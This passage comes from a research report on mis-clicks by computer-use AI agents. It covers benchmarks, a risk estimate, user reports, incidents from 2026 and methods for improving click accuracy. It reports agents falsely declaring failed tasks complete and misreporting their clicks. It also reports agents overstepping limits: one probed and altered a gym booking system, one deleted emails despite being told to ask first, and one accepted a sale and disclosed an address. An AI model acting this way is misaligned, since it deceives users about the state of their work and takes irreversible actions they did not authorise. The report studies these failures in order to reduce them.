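OSWorld 2.0 gives the most direct evidence about recovery in long tasks. The researchers divided five models' runs into short windows and labelled what the agent was doing in each. Every model with published figures spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair combined. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. Since these agents failed most of their tasks, the low shares more plausibly mean that many mistakes went unnoticed or uncorrected than that the agents made few mistakes.

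The researchers found that agents handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped checks, so most of those mistakes were not mis-clicks. But a mis-click is more dangerous when an agent is poor at recovering from mistakes, because the agent may treat the unintended result as part of the normal state of the task.

Results also vary between operating systems. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks that take people an average of 67.5 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 68.5% of them, and people in 77.3%. Three leading models beat people on Linux, but the best model results on macOS and iOS were 25.6 and 33.5 percentage points below people's. An agent that copes well with its mistakes on Linux may do much worse on a phone.

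### Noticing an unexpected result

To correct a mis-click, an agent must first notice that the screen did not change as intended. Pillai and colleagues tested part of this ability in July 2026, using recordings of people doing office work on Linux. They gave eight models a benchmark of 2,013 items.

Models were shown 1,550 pairs of screenshots, each taken before and after an action, and had to identify the action. The best models reached an F1 score of 0.96 for clicks. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real clicks that the model recognised with the share of its "click" answers that were right. Always answering "click" would score 0.83, because clicks made up 70.8% of the pairs. The best F1 score for keyboard commands was 0.66, and no model named the exact keys more than 46.4% of the time.

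The other 463 items contained three screenshots in shuffled order. In 105 of them, one screenshot was a decoy from a different recording, and the models had to identify it and order the other two. The models were not told whether a decoy was present, so random guessing would succeed 8.3% of the time. The best results were 65.1% without a decoy and 65.7% with one.

In the setting where Claude Opus 4.8 spotted the decoy most often, in 97.1% of cases, it got the whole answer right only 51.4% of the time. So a model can recognise that a window does not belong to its task and still fail to tell whether the task has moved forward or back. Two of the weaker models often repeated the order in which they had received the screenshots, which accounted for 38% to 46% of their errors.

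These results probably make noticing a mis-click look easier than it is. Pillai and colleagues removed pairs of screenshots in which the action was ambiguous, keeping 1,550 of 2,732, which would have excluded many silent changes. The models also identified actions without a goal to compare with the result. A working agent already has a record of its click but must judge whether the click had the intended effect. The intended action can bias that judgment, as when Claude reported clicking "Place Order" after hitting another window in Xu's timing experiment.

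Knowing the goal can help a separate checker catch mistakes. In the *AgentSynth* study, researchers altered successful runs so that they narrowly missed their goal, for instance by saving a file under a slightly wrong name. An automatic checker that knew the task wrongly accepted 12% of these runs. However, the checker judged finished work, while an agent has to catch a mistake before taking further steps that depend on it.

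Agents often declare a task complete when they have failed it. In one MatToolBench task, Doubao-seed-1-8 declared success after six steps because a toolbar tab was highlighted. Avantage, the program it was using, highlights that tab by default, and the agent had not yet imported any data. Averaged across five programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had failed 35.3% of the graphical tasks it declared complete, and GPT-5.4 had failed 62.7%.

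## When does a mis-click submit something that cannot be taken back?

Most mis-clicks cost an agent a few steps or, at worst, the task. A mis-click does irreversible harm only when five conditions coincide:

1. The click lands on another interface element, not on the background.
2. That element performs a committing action, such as paying or deleting.
3. Nothing interrupts the action, such as a confirmation dialog or a password prompt.
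4. The required fields already contain acceptable values.
5. The effect leaves the user's control before anyone notices the mistake.

### The conditions on the invoice page

Suppose the agent on the invoice page from the first section aims at "Review details" but clicks just inside "Pay now". That click meets the first condition, whereas a click in the gap between the buttons would not. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of how well phone agents recover from failures, makes the same distinction in its scoring. Its automatic judge accepts a "harmless missed tap" if the tap committed nothing wrong and the agent can try again.

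The second condition depends on what "Pay now" does. On some sites it charges a stored card, while on others it only opens a page for entering card details. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes rules for recognising web actions with lasting effects. Before a click, the software treats links as safe and buttons as potentially destructive, except those with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh". It also treats the Enter key as potentially destructive. After the click, it checks what the browser sent to the website. A GET request normally just fetches data, whereas POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server.

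If both controls on the invoice page are buttons, the first rule flags both, and only the network traffic shows which one made a payment, by which time the payment has started. The rules are also rough, because some websites use ordinary links to unsubscribe a user or cancel a booking, and a POST request may only add an item to a shopping cart.

A confirmation dialog would stop the payment at the third condition, unless the agent simply clicked through it. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn of "irreversibility blindness", in which an agent clicks "Confirm Delete" as readily as "Next". Their position paper gives no figures on how often this happens. A vague dialog may not help either. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested Gitea, a code-hosting program in which the "Delete" links for three different labels all opened the same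 confirmation dialog. If such a dialog does not name the item, an agent that clicked the wrong link could then confirm the wrong deletion.

The fourth condition holds if the page already has a payment method and an amount. If either is missing, the site will probably show an error and take no money. Agents fill in forms as they go, so the same mis-click becomes more dangerous towards the end of a task. Deleting a file usually needs no form, only a selected file.

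The fifth condition depends on timing. A user can often cancel a payment scheduled for the next day, but an instant transfer may be complete before the agent receives its next screenshot. The agent may also not notice that it made the payment, in which case the user learns of it only from a bank statement.

### A rough estimate

The expected number of unintended commitments in one task is:

$$E = n \times m \times h \times c$$

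In this formula, *n* is the number of clicks in the task, *m* is the share of clicks that miss, *h* is the share of misses that hit another element, and *c* is the share of those hits that commit the user to something. With 40 clicks, a 2% miss rate, 80% of misses hitting an element and 2% of those hits committing the user, the result is:

$$40 \times 0.02 \times 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.0128$$

That is about 13 unintended commitments per 1,000 tasks, or on average about one every 11 weeks for someone who gives an agent one such task a day.

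The last input, *c*, combines the second, third and fourth conditions. It would be 2% if, for example, 8% of the wrongly clicked elements were committing controls, half of those worked without a dialog, and half of the ones without a dialog had their fields filled in. The formula leaves out the fifth condition, so the 13 include commitments that the user could still reverse.

Only one of the four inputs was measured directly. The table shows how the estimate changes when one input varies and the others stay the same.

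| Input | Value used | Basis | Range tried | Unintended commitments per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per task | 40 | assumed | 15 to 87 | 5 to 28 |
| Miss rate | 2% | assumed | 0.5% to 7% | 3 to 45 |
| Misses that hit another element | 80% | measured on small open models | 74% to 88% | 12 to 14 |
| Hits that commit the user | 2% | assumed | 0.2% to 10% | 1 to 64 |

The estimate ranges from about one unintended commitment in 9,000 tasks, if all four inputs are at the low end, to about one in two, if all are at the high end. It is therefore more useful for showing which inputs matter than for predicting a rate.

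The number of clicks varies widely with the kind of work. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports averages of about 10 to 15 steps per task for three agents, and not every step is a click. Claude Opus 4.7 made roughly 87 clicks per task on OSWorld 2.0, where the tasks are much longer.

The 2% miss rate is a guess at how often a leading model misses buttons of ordinary size. The best open models that Yuan and colleagues tested missed about 4% to 7% of the targets in ScreenSpot-V2. The same models' clicks failed to do what the instruction asked 7% to 8% of the time on Oscar, a demonstration online shop.

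The 80% figure lies within the 74% to 88% range that Zhang and colleagues found in the ConClick study, but it is probably too high for websites, where several elements often do the same thing. In Gitea, for example, a user can open a saved change to the code by clicking either its ID or its description. If the official target is the ID, a click on the description counts as a miss, although the result is the same.

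Yuan and colleagues measured how often a click outside the target's box still does what the instruction asked. Their software carried out each click in a browser, blocked any request that would have changed data on the server, and compared the result with what clicking the official target did. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,586 instructions in Gitea and 1,147 in Oscar. Of the clicks outside the box, 18% to 21% in Gitea and 30% to 38% in Oscar still did what was asked. These instructions named the text on the element, which often matched several elements equally well. When the researchers had a language model reword them as natural requests, the combined shares were 14% in Gitea and 35% in Oscar.

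If a fifth to a third of misses on websites are harmless in this way, and all of them count as hits on another element, the share of misses that hit a truly wrong element falls from 80% to 47–60%, and the estimate falls to 7–10 per 1,000 tasks. Estimates for desktop programs and phone apps need almost no such correction, because Yuan and colleagues judged that only about 1% of misses there would have had the right effect in screenshots from ScreenSpot-V2, compared with 14% on websites.

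The share of wrong hits that commit the user is the least certain input, and no published study appears to have measured it. Yuan and colleagues' software could help, because it records whether each click opens a dialog or sends a request that would change data on the server. They have released their maps of what each part of a page does when clicked. Anyone could use these to count the controls that commit the user in Gitea and Oscar, though two programs would be a small sample.

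The risk also varies widely from click to click, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that half of the wrong-element clicks on the invoice page hit "Pay now", and that the button charges a stored card immediately. With the same miss rate, a click meant for "Review details" has a 0.8% chance of starting an unwanted payment, 25 times the risk of the average click in the estimate. Most clicks in a task have almost no such risk, because the screen has no control that commits an action or a dialog would open first.

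### Severity and reversibility

The estimate counts every commitment equally, so saving a setting counts as much as emptying a bank account. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into three classes: reversible, compensatable and irreversible. After a reversible action, the user can restore the earlier state. A compensatable action cannot be undone, but a further action can make up for at least part of it, as when a second message corrects the first. An irreversible action can be neither undone nor made up for. The table applies these classes to six common kinds of action.

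| Action | Example of a mistake | What the user can do | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | replacing a paragraph in an unsent email | press undo or retype it | reversible |
| Submitting a form | sending an unfinished application | amend or withdraw it, if the recipient allows | reversible or compensatable |
| Sending a message | emailing the wrong person | send a correction | compensatable, except for disclosed secrets |
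| Making a purchase | ordering the wrong item | cancel or return it, if the seller allows | usually compensatable |
| Transferring money | paying the wrong person | ask the bank or the recipient for help | often irreversible after settlement |
| Deleting data | removing a folder | restore it from a recycle bin or backup, if there is one | reversible or irreversible |

The table runs roughly from mild to severe, but the details of a case can change the order. An email that discloses a medical record may do more harm than a small transfer to the wrong account. A mistake can also be irreversible without being severe. OpenAI gives a typo in a sent email as an example of a very minor mistake, even though the sender cannot take the email back. Its example of a severe mistake is a large transfer to the wrong party.

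*From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a study of actions on phones, used workshops to develop a broader classification that also covers whether an action affects other people, how long the effects last, and whether the user can easily tell that the action succeeded. One of its examples is an app that turns off a garden watering system remotely. A user away from home cannot see whether the water has stopped. One more tap might reverse a mis-click in such an app, but the user would first have to learn that it had happened.

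### OpenAI's test of 100 prompts

The nearest published measurement to the estimate comes from January 2025. OpenAI gave the model behind Operator 100 prompts resembling tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model ran without the safeguards that OpenAI later added, such as confirmations. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which a user could reverse within a few minutes. OpenAI described the other 5 as irreversible to some degree or possibly severe:

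- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the model wrongly removed labels from many emails at once
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

OpenAI does not say which of these, if any, were pointing errors. Clicking the wrong suggestion in an address field could send an email to the wrong person, and clicking one row too low on a menu could order the wrong dish. But the model could equally have misunderstood the request. It could also have misread the screen, since OpenAI reports in the same document that Operator often made mistakes when copying long strings, such as passwords for software services.

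An error that is easy to correct can still cause harm if the user doesn't notice it in time. The user can correct the reminder's date in seconds, but may miss a dose before discovering that it is wrong.

Five serious errors in 100 prompts equals 50 per 1,000 tasks, about four times the estimated 13 unintended commitments from mis-clicks. The gap is plausible because the 50 include errors of every kind. But the sample is small, and the true rate for that model could easily have been between 2% and 11%. If mis-clicks were serious as often as Operator's errors were (5 of 13), about 5 of the 13 unintended commitments per 1,000 tasks would be serious, but no evidence shows that the proportions are the same. Newer models also point more accurately and work under more safeguards, so the test is best treated as a historical baseline.

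### What users report

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, collected users' accounts of unexpected and unwelcome results from agents. They searched Reddit for terms such as "Operator", "Computer Use", "UI-TARS" and "mistake", screened 1,850 posts and kept 221. They then interviewed 14 people with experience of such agents for 30 to 40 minutes each and grouped all the accounts by theme. Because the researchers searched specifically for problems, their study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

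Several accounts are consistent with mis-clicks. One user asked for flights on the 19th and the 26th, and the agent selected the 18th and the 27th, which are usually right beside the correct dates on a calendar. Two others described an agent that kept selecting the wrong spreadsheet columns, often off by one. An interviewee found that agents became less accurate as buttons got smaller. Another laid grid lines over a picture of the screen to help an agent aim, but the agent often got one coordinate right and the other wrong.

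The clearest evidence of a coordinate error is a comment from a user whose agent announced a click at (637, 20) but clicked at (1274, 40), exactly double both coordinates. A scaling error on a high-density display would produce this doubling, so the fault was probably in the software that carried out the click, not in the model's choice of coordinates. The study does not mention any harm from the misplaced click.

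Another Reddit user reported that an agent had accidentally ordered two items without telling them. An agent might do this by clicking a button again because the first click seemed to have no effect. But the researchers also describe agents that ordered too much because the instruction did not give a quantity, which is a planning error. There isn't enough detail available to tell which happened here.

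Two interviewees made points relevant to the third condition. One said that an agent cannot complete a face scan for its user, so a shop that requires a scan before payment would stop an accidental order. The other said that payment without a password makes the results of an agent's actions much less certain. A third interviewee worried that a wrong click on a car's touchscreen could unlock the doors or switch off the power, but did not describe a case of this happening.

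Zhang, Chen and colleagues also attribute a story about a lost screen recording to an interviewee. It matches the one Anthropic told in 2024 almost word for word, so the two probably describe the same event and should not count as independent evidence.

### Public incidents in 2026

News reports from 2026 describe several unwanted orders, messages and deletions by AI agents. None of them establishes that a mis-click was to blame.

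In November, the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the agent as saying that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out". If that is accurate, Smith placed the order himself and did not notice the eggs. The agent first suggested that it had misread a line on the list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no line for eggs, it said it had added them without a reason. A stray click could have added one carton, but four would need several clicks or a wrong quantity. The agent's explanation is weak evidence because the agent had no record of the choice and was guessing afterwards.

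In September, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" when the agent asked for permission. He had expected it to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta replied that the agent had not breached its privacy controls and promised a clearer permission prompt. The agent acted deliberately, under a broader permission than Robb had understood.

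An Australian user asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the person in first place and then could not put that person back. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* reports that the agent was testing whether the booking system checked who was allowed to cancel a reservation. The agent appears to have sent commands directly to that system, without using a pointer.

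In another case, a manager at Meta told an agent to clean up her inbox but to ask before doing anything. It began deleting emails without asking, and she lost hundreds while trying to stop it from another device, according to *Když AI agenti nejprve jednají a až pak přemýšlí*, an article in the Czech technology magazine Computertrends. The agent failed to follow an instruction, so more accurate clicking would not have saved the emails.

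There appears to be no public report of a payment, message or deletion traced to a wrong coordinate. The lost screen recording comes closest, but the exact cause of the loss is unknown. The Reddit user's doubled coordinates were a clear coordinate error with no reported loss.

This lack of reports is only weak evidence that such accidents are rare. People seldom report small losses to journalists, and lists of AI incidents tend to focus on other things. Mint reports that by May 2026 a database kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contained 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intent. Those cases involved overreach and attempts to avoid detection, so an ordinary mis-click would probably not qualify.

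Testers can overlook unintended submissions too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a paper on automatically checking agents' work, points out that a scoring checklist written before a task cannot cover every unwanted side effect, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. It recommends separately reviewing everything the agent did, with larger penalties for more serious side effects.

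Tracing a loss to a wrong coordinate would require a record of what the model intended to click as well as where it clicked. In one of Wang and colleagues' GUI-Perturbed tests, a model told to click "Notifications" correctly described that entry as below "Privacy and data" and above "Security and logins", but gave coordinates somewhere else. Companies that run agents may hold records like this for real purchases and messages, but none appears to have published a count of how many went wrong this way.

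## What makes clicks more accurate?

A method can raise accuracy without lowering the wrong-element rate, the share of all clicks that land on a wrong element. For example, a method that corrects only clicks that would have landed on empty background makes the model miss less often but doesn't change the expected number of unwanted payments.

Most researchers publish only accuracy. The ConClick study by Zhang and colleagues is an exception and provides nearly all the wrong-element rates below.

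### Training on distractors that models really clicked

Ordinary click training gives a model a screenshot, an instruction and the correct coordinates. It doesn't show the model which other element it is likely to click by mistake. ConClick, the training method that Zhang and colleagues developed after studying wrong clicks, adds this information in four steps:

1. **Collect distractors.** The researchers ran two models, GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B, on training examples from Click100K and looked for cases in which both clicked the same wrong element. A third model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, checked that the official target was right and the clicked element was wrong. This left 4,292 pairs of a target and a distractor, to which the researchers added 4,292 ordinary examples.
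2. **Score regions of the screen.** At the end of the prompt, the model's attention scores indicate how strongly it is drawing on each visual token. ConClick learns how to combine scores from several layers into one number, *s<sub>i</sub>*, for each visual token *i*.
3. **Compare the regions.** Two losses penalise the model when a distractor scores close to the target or above it.
4. **Combine the losses.** For the paired examples, training adds the two losses, at a low weight, to the usual loss for writing coordinates. Ordinary examples use only the usual loss.

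The score of a region *B* that contains *N<sub>B</sub>* visual tokens is:

$$S(B) = \log\left(\frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{i \in B} e^{s_i}\right)$$

Dividing by *N<sub>B</sub>* stops large buttons from scoring higher just because they cover more tokens. The ranking loss and the margin loss are:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log\frac{e^{S(T)}}{\sum_{B \in C} e^{S(B)}}, \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\mu + S(D) - S(T)}\right)$$

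*T* is the target and *D* is the distractor that the two models clicked. *C* lists both of them and up to three other regions that currently score highest. The margin *μ*, set to 0.3, is the lead the target should have over the distractor.

Suppose the list contains only two buttons, "Review details" with a score of 2.0 and "Pay now" with a score of 1.8. The ranking loss is 0.60 and the margin loss is 0.74. If training lowers the score of "Pay now" to 0, the losses fall to 0.13 and 0.17. When the list contains more regions, training with the ranking loss also lowers the scores of other elements the model might wrongly click.

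The trained model still writes its coordinates as digits. The new losses affect its clicks indirectly, by changing the attention those digits depend on. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Training | Hits the target | Hits another element |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.71% | 33.84% |
| 8,584 random click examples | 59.90% | 32.64% |
| ConClick's examples, usual loss only | 62.43% | 32.26% |
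| ConClick's examples with both new losses | 66.03% | 30.30% |

Almost half the 11-point gain in accuracy came from training on random click examples. Some of that may come from a change of format, because the untrained model gave click positions in pixels and the trained versions used a 1000-by-1000 grid. The two new losses contributed about a third of the accuracy gain but more than half of the fall in wrong-element clicks. They therefore help the model avoid distractors, but the effect is modest. Out of 1,581 clicks, the number that hit a wrong element fell from 535 to 479.

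The method helped other models less. Compared with training on random examples, it added 6.1 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 2.4 for the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 1.1 for InternVL3.5-8B.

### Rewarding clicks that come close

Reinforcement learning usually gives a click a reward of 1 if it lands inside the target and 0 if it doesn't. The model tries each instruction several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than average. If every attempt misses, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from that instruction, even if one click was a single pixel from the target.

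Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, use a reward that falls smoothly with distance from the target's centre, (*c<sub>x</sub>*, *c<sub>y</sub>*):

$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-c_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y-c_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right)$$

Here *σ<sub>x</sub>* is half the target's width and *σ<sub>y</sub>* is half its height, so the same error reduces the reward less for larger targets. The model draws a box and clicks its centre, (*x*, *y*). A second reward measures how well the box matches the target's position and size.

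On the invoice page, where "Review details" is the target, the first reward works out as follows.

| Click | Where it lands | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (510, 742) | centre of "Review details" | 1.00 |
| (588, 742) | gap between the buttons | 0.54 |
| (604, 742) | just inside "Pay now" | 0.41 |
| (510, 790) | empty space 30 pixels below "Review details" | 0.03 |

The reward depends only on distance, not on what the click would press, so the click that starts a payment gets about 14 times the reward of the harmless click below the button.

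Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 examples, using smooth rewards that also gave credit for near misses. It scored 93.3% on ScreenSpot-V2, compared with 87.4% for the best hit-or-miss reward. The hit-or-miss result is a weak baseline, since the paper lists the model at 88.8% before this training. A version that used the smooth reward inside the target but gave nothing outside it scored 88.4%, so most of the benefit came from giving credit for near misses.

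GUI-G² scored 47.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, up from 26.8% before training. SE-GUI-7B, which another group trained with a simpler distance reward, scored 47.3%, so the shape of the reward may matter little for small targets. When Zhang and colleagues ran both models on the same benchmark, GUI-G² hit a wrong element with 33.1% of its clicks and SE-GUI-7B with 37.5%. They give no figure for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether either reward reduced such clicks.

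### Choosing a patch instead of writing digits

Digits are an awkward way to express a position, since changing one digit can move a click by one pixel or by hundreds. *GUI-Actor* (2025) describes a model that writes a placeholder where the coordinates would normally go. An added component compares this placeholder with every image patch and gives patch *i* a share *a<sub>i</sub>* of its attention. The shares add up to 1, and the model clicks where attention is highest. The training loss is:

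$$L = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{a_i}$$

The desired share, *p<sub>i</sub>*, is equal across the patches that the target touches and zero elsewhere. If the target touches four patches, each should receive 25% of the attention. If each receives only 12.5%, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, whether the rest goes to "Pay now" or to blank space. Like the GUI-G² reward, this loss does not distinguish distractors from the background.

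The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B on the same set of about a million screenshots. The version that chose patches scored 40.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and the one that wrote coordinates scored 15.6%. Their scores on ScreenSpot-V2 were much closer, at 89.5% and 87.0%. More training data can make up much of the difference. UI-TARS-7B, which also writes coordinates but was trained on a much larger dataset, scored 35.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

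Patches are also too coarse for some targets. A patch counts as correct in training even if the target covers only a corner of it, so a click in the middle of a correct patch can miss a small checkbox.

The attention map provides several candidate regions. A smaller second model, called the verifier, receives the screenshot with a red circle drawn on one candidate and judges whether that candidate fits the instruction. It checks up to 20 candidates, starting with the one that received the most attention, and accepts the first that passes a confidence threshold. This raised the score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 40.7% to 44.2%. The verifier's training included circles on wrong elements, so it may well reduce wrong-element clicks, but the paper reports only accuracy.

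Without the verifier, GUI-Actor hit a wrong element with 43.8% of its clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, the highest rate among the nine models Zhang and colleagues compared. V2P-7B had the second-highest rate, at 41.7%. Its training also works on attention and suppresses the background, which could push misses onto other elements. Two models are limited evidence, but they show that a better pointing method does not guarantee fewer dangerous clicks.

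### Zooming in before the click

Other methods leave the model unchanged and have it locate the target a second time. The simplest is to crop the screenshot around the model's first guess, enlarge the crop and ask the model again. This helps most when the software has shrunk the original screenshot. In the earlier example, shrinking a 3840 by 2160 screenshot to 1280 by 720 left a 16-pixel checkbox about 5 pixels wide. A crop of the original covering a third of its width and height fits into 1280 by 720 without shrinking, so the checkbox stays 16 pixels wide and a 3-pixel error in the crop is also 3 pixels on the screen.

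The software then converts the answer back to the full screen. For the horizontal coordinate:

$$x = x_0 + \frac{u}{z}$$

Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the left edge of the crop, *u* is the model's answer within the enlarged crop and *z* is the enlargement.

ZoomClick, which Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Zoom in, Click out*, repeatedly crops and enlarges the screenshot. It raised UI-Venus-72B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 61.9% to 73.1%. But if a crop leaves out the target, enlarging that crop cannot help. *What Happens Before Decoding?* (2026) also points out that although zooming changes the model's input, the model still has to select a target in one attempt from each view. Zooming should therefore help more with a blurred checkbox than with two clearly visible buttons that the model confuses.

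Zhang and colleagues tested ZoomClick on three smaller models and compared it with their own method, ReClick. In the table, "target" is the share of clicks that hit the target and "wrong" is the share that hit another element. ConClick-8B is Qwen3-VL-8B after ConClick training.

| Model | Method | ScreenSpot-Pro: target | ScreenSpot-Pro: wrong | MMBench-GUI L2: target | MMBench-GUI L2: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
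| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | One look | 49.7% | 33.0% | 75.4% | 20.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | ZoomClick | 57.2% | 35.5% | 73.6% | 21.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | ReClick | 61.2% | 30.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| GTA1-7B | One look | 55.3% | 35.4% | 83.9% | 14.8% |
| GTA1-7B | ZoomClick | 59.3% | 37.4% | 80.8% | 17.6% |
| GTA1-7B | ReClick | 65.2% | 30.3% | 84.7% | 14.5% |
| ConClick-8B | One look | 66.0% | 30.3% | 86.3% | 13.1% |
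| ConClick-8B | ZoomClick | 66.9% | 29.6% | 84.0% | 15.1% |
| ConClick-8B | ReClick | 72.4% | 25.9% | 87.3% | 12.1% |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, ZoomClick made UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B more accurate, but both models also hit wrong elements about two percentage points more often. On MMBench-GUI L2, where targets are generally easier to hit, ZoomClick made all three models less accurate. Cropping removes an element's surroundings, which may be needed to distinguish it from a similar element elsewhere. But Zhang and colleagues were testing ZoomClick as a rival method, and its developers might have chosen better settings for these models.

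*UI-Zoomer* (2026) describes a more selective method, which asks the model for several guesses and zooms only if they suggest that it is uncertain. The spread of the guesses determines the size of the crop. The paper reports gains of up to 13.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Current Claude models can request an enlarged view, a feature Anthropic turned on by default in the August 2026 version of its tool. Clicks still use the full screenshot's coordinates, so Claude must work out where the enlarged control lies in the full screenshot. The feature may therefore help more with reading small labels than with aiming precisely.

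### Comparing several candidate clicks

ReClick also uses enlarged crops, but it looks beyond the first guess:

1. The model clicks on the full screenshot as usual, which gives the first candidate.
2. The software divides the screen into four overlapping crops and scores them with the region formula from ConClick. It keeps the two with the highest scores, since these may contain competing elements.
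3. It makes a third crop around the first click, enlarges all three crops to twice their size and asks the model for one click in each.
4. It gives each of the four candidates two scores and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

The final choice is:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\left[\hat{S}_{\text{cross}}(p) + \hat{S}_{\text{agree}}(p)\right]$$

*S*<sub>cross</sub> measures the probability the model assigns to a candidate's coordinates in the other views that include that spot. *S*<sub>agree</sub> is higher for candidates closer to the others. The hats mean that the software has put both scores on a common scale.

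If three candidate clicks land on "Review details" and one lands on "Pay now", the rule rejects the "Pay now" click because it is furthest from the rest, unless the other views strongly support it. If three candidates land on "Pay now", the same rule can replace a correct first click with a click on "Pay now".

ReClick raised ConClick-8B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 66.03% to 72.36% (100 more hits) and cut its wrong-element clicks from 30.30% to 25.87% (70 fewer). ConClick training had produced 179 more hits but only 56 fewer wrong-element clicks, so a larger share of ReClick's gain came from avoiding wrong elements. ReClick also lowered the wrong-element rate of the two models that had no ConClick training.

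When Zhang and colleagues removed the two crops chosen by score, accuracy dropped to 66.29%, almost the same as with one look. A closer view of the first guess therefore helped little by itself, and the improvement depended on checking other places where the target might be.

ReClick needs up to four passes through the model for each click, plus some extra computation to compare the candidates. The delay gives the screen more time to change before the click arrives. ReClick also needs the model's attention scores and probabilities, so developers generally can't use it with a closed model they access over the internet. It is unclear how much ReClick would improve a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which already hits 92.7% of the same targets without extra tools.

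Using the extra computation for written reasoning has been less successful. In the GUI-G² experiments, a version that reasoned before clicking scored 88.7% on ScreenSpot-V2, compared with 93.3% for one that answered directly. Jahin and Parvez asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason through the spatial instructions in GUI-PRIMITIVES and found a gain of only 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The model often named the spatial relation correctly but then wrote the wrong coordinates.

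### Numbered marks

Software can also draw a number on each element, ask the model to choose one, and then click the centre of the chosen element, so the model doesn't have to write coordinates. Jahin and Parvez tried this with four models on GUI-PRIMITIVES, marking the target and the other element of its pair.

| Model | Without marks | With two marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
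| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

Three of the models gained 35 to 57 percentage points. These gains are an upper bound on what marks could achieve in practice, because the researchers had already narrowed the screen to two candidates. Guessing between two marks would score 50%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and OS-Atlas-Base-7B did little better. Only GPT-5 clearly used the marks to find the right element.

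Claude Opus 4.7's gain of 9 points was not statistically significant. Jahin and Parvez suggest that the model already used similar logic without marks, but that does not explain a score lower than random choice would give. The model may have misread the marks or answered in a form the software could not use.

In everyday use, a program would have to find and number every element. If it overlooked the target, the model could not choose it. On a crowded screen, the numbered marks could also cover one another. Marks can also make an easy task harder. Without them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could find items by their position in a list 81% of the time, and adding marks lowered that by 32 percentage points.

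Numbered marks prevent small slips, such as aiming at "Review details" and landing 24 pixels too far right, on "Pay now". But they also remove harmless misses, such as clicks on empty space, because a model that picks the wrong number always clicks the middle of a wrong element. A system with marks could therefore be more accurate overall and still press more wrong buttons.

### Using the structure of the page

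On many websites, an agent can identify a control without pointing at all. Browsers maintain an accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that screen readers use to help blind people. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers, explains how Claude can read this tree as text. On the invoice page, it might include these two lines:

- `button "Review details" [ref_7]`
- `button "Pay now" [ref_8]`

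Claude sends a command to click `ref_7`, and the software finds the matching button on the page. This eliminates slips of a few pixels and errors in scaling coordinates. The reference also keeps working if the layout shifts.

The model can still choose `ref_8`. The tree may even make some choices harder, because several "Delete" links can have the same name in the text, while their positions on the screen show what each one deletes. No published figures appear to compare how often models choose the wrong element with references and with coordinates on the same tasks.

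Some content has no useful entry in the tree:

- drawings and maps that a program paints onto a canvas
- video and remote-desktop windows
- long lists that load only the rows in view
- parts of a page that come from another website

Claude has to fall back on screenshots and coordinates when it can't use references to page elements. *Keyboard & Mouse*, a guide to the widely used browser automation program Playwright, also recommends references by default, and coordinates for canvas applications and controls without accessibility data. Anthropic's tool for whole desktops works only with screenshots and coordinates.

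References can also go out of date when the page changes. Playwright then reports an error and clicks nothing, which is safer than clicking an old coordinate and hitting whatever has moved there. With Claude, the developer's own software has to check for outdated references, because Anthropic's servers cannot detect them. Anthropic also warns developers not to renumber elements while Claude may still be using the old numbers. If `ref_7` were reassigned to a "Pay now" button, a request that was correct under the old numbering would start a payment.

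The scripts that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra can also find a button by its name. But if a script clicks a coordinate instead, it has the usual aiming problems.

### Using the keyboard

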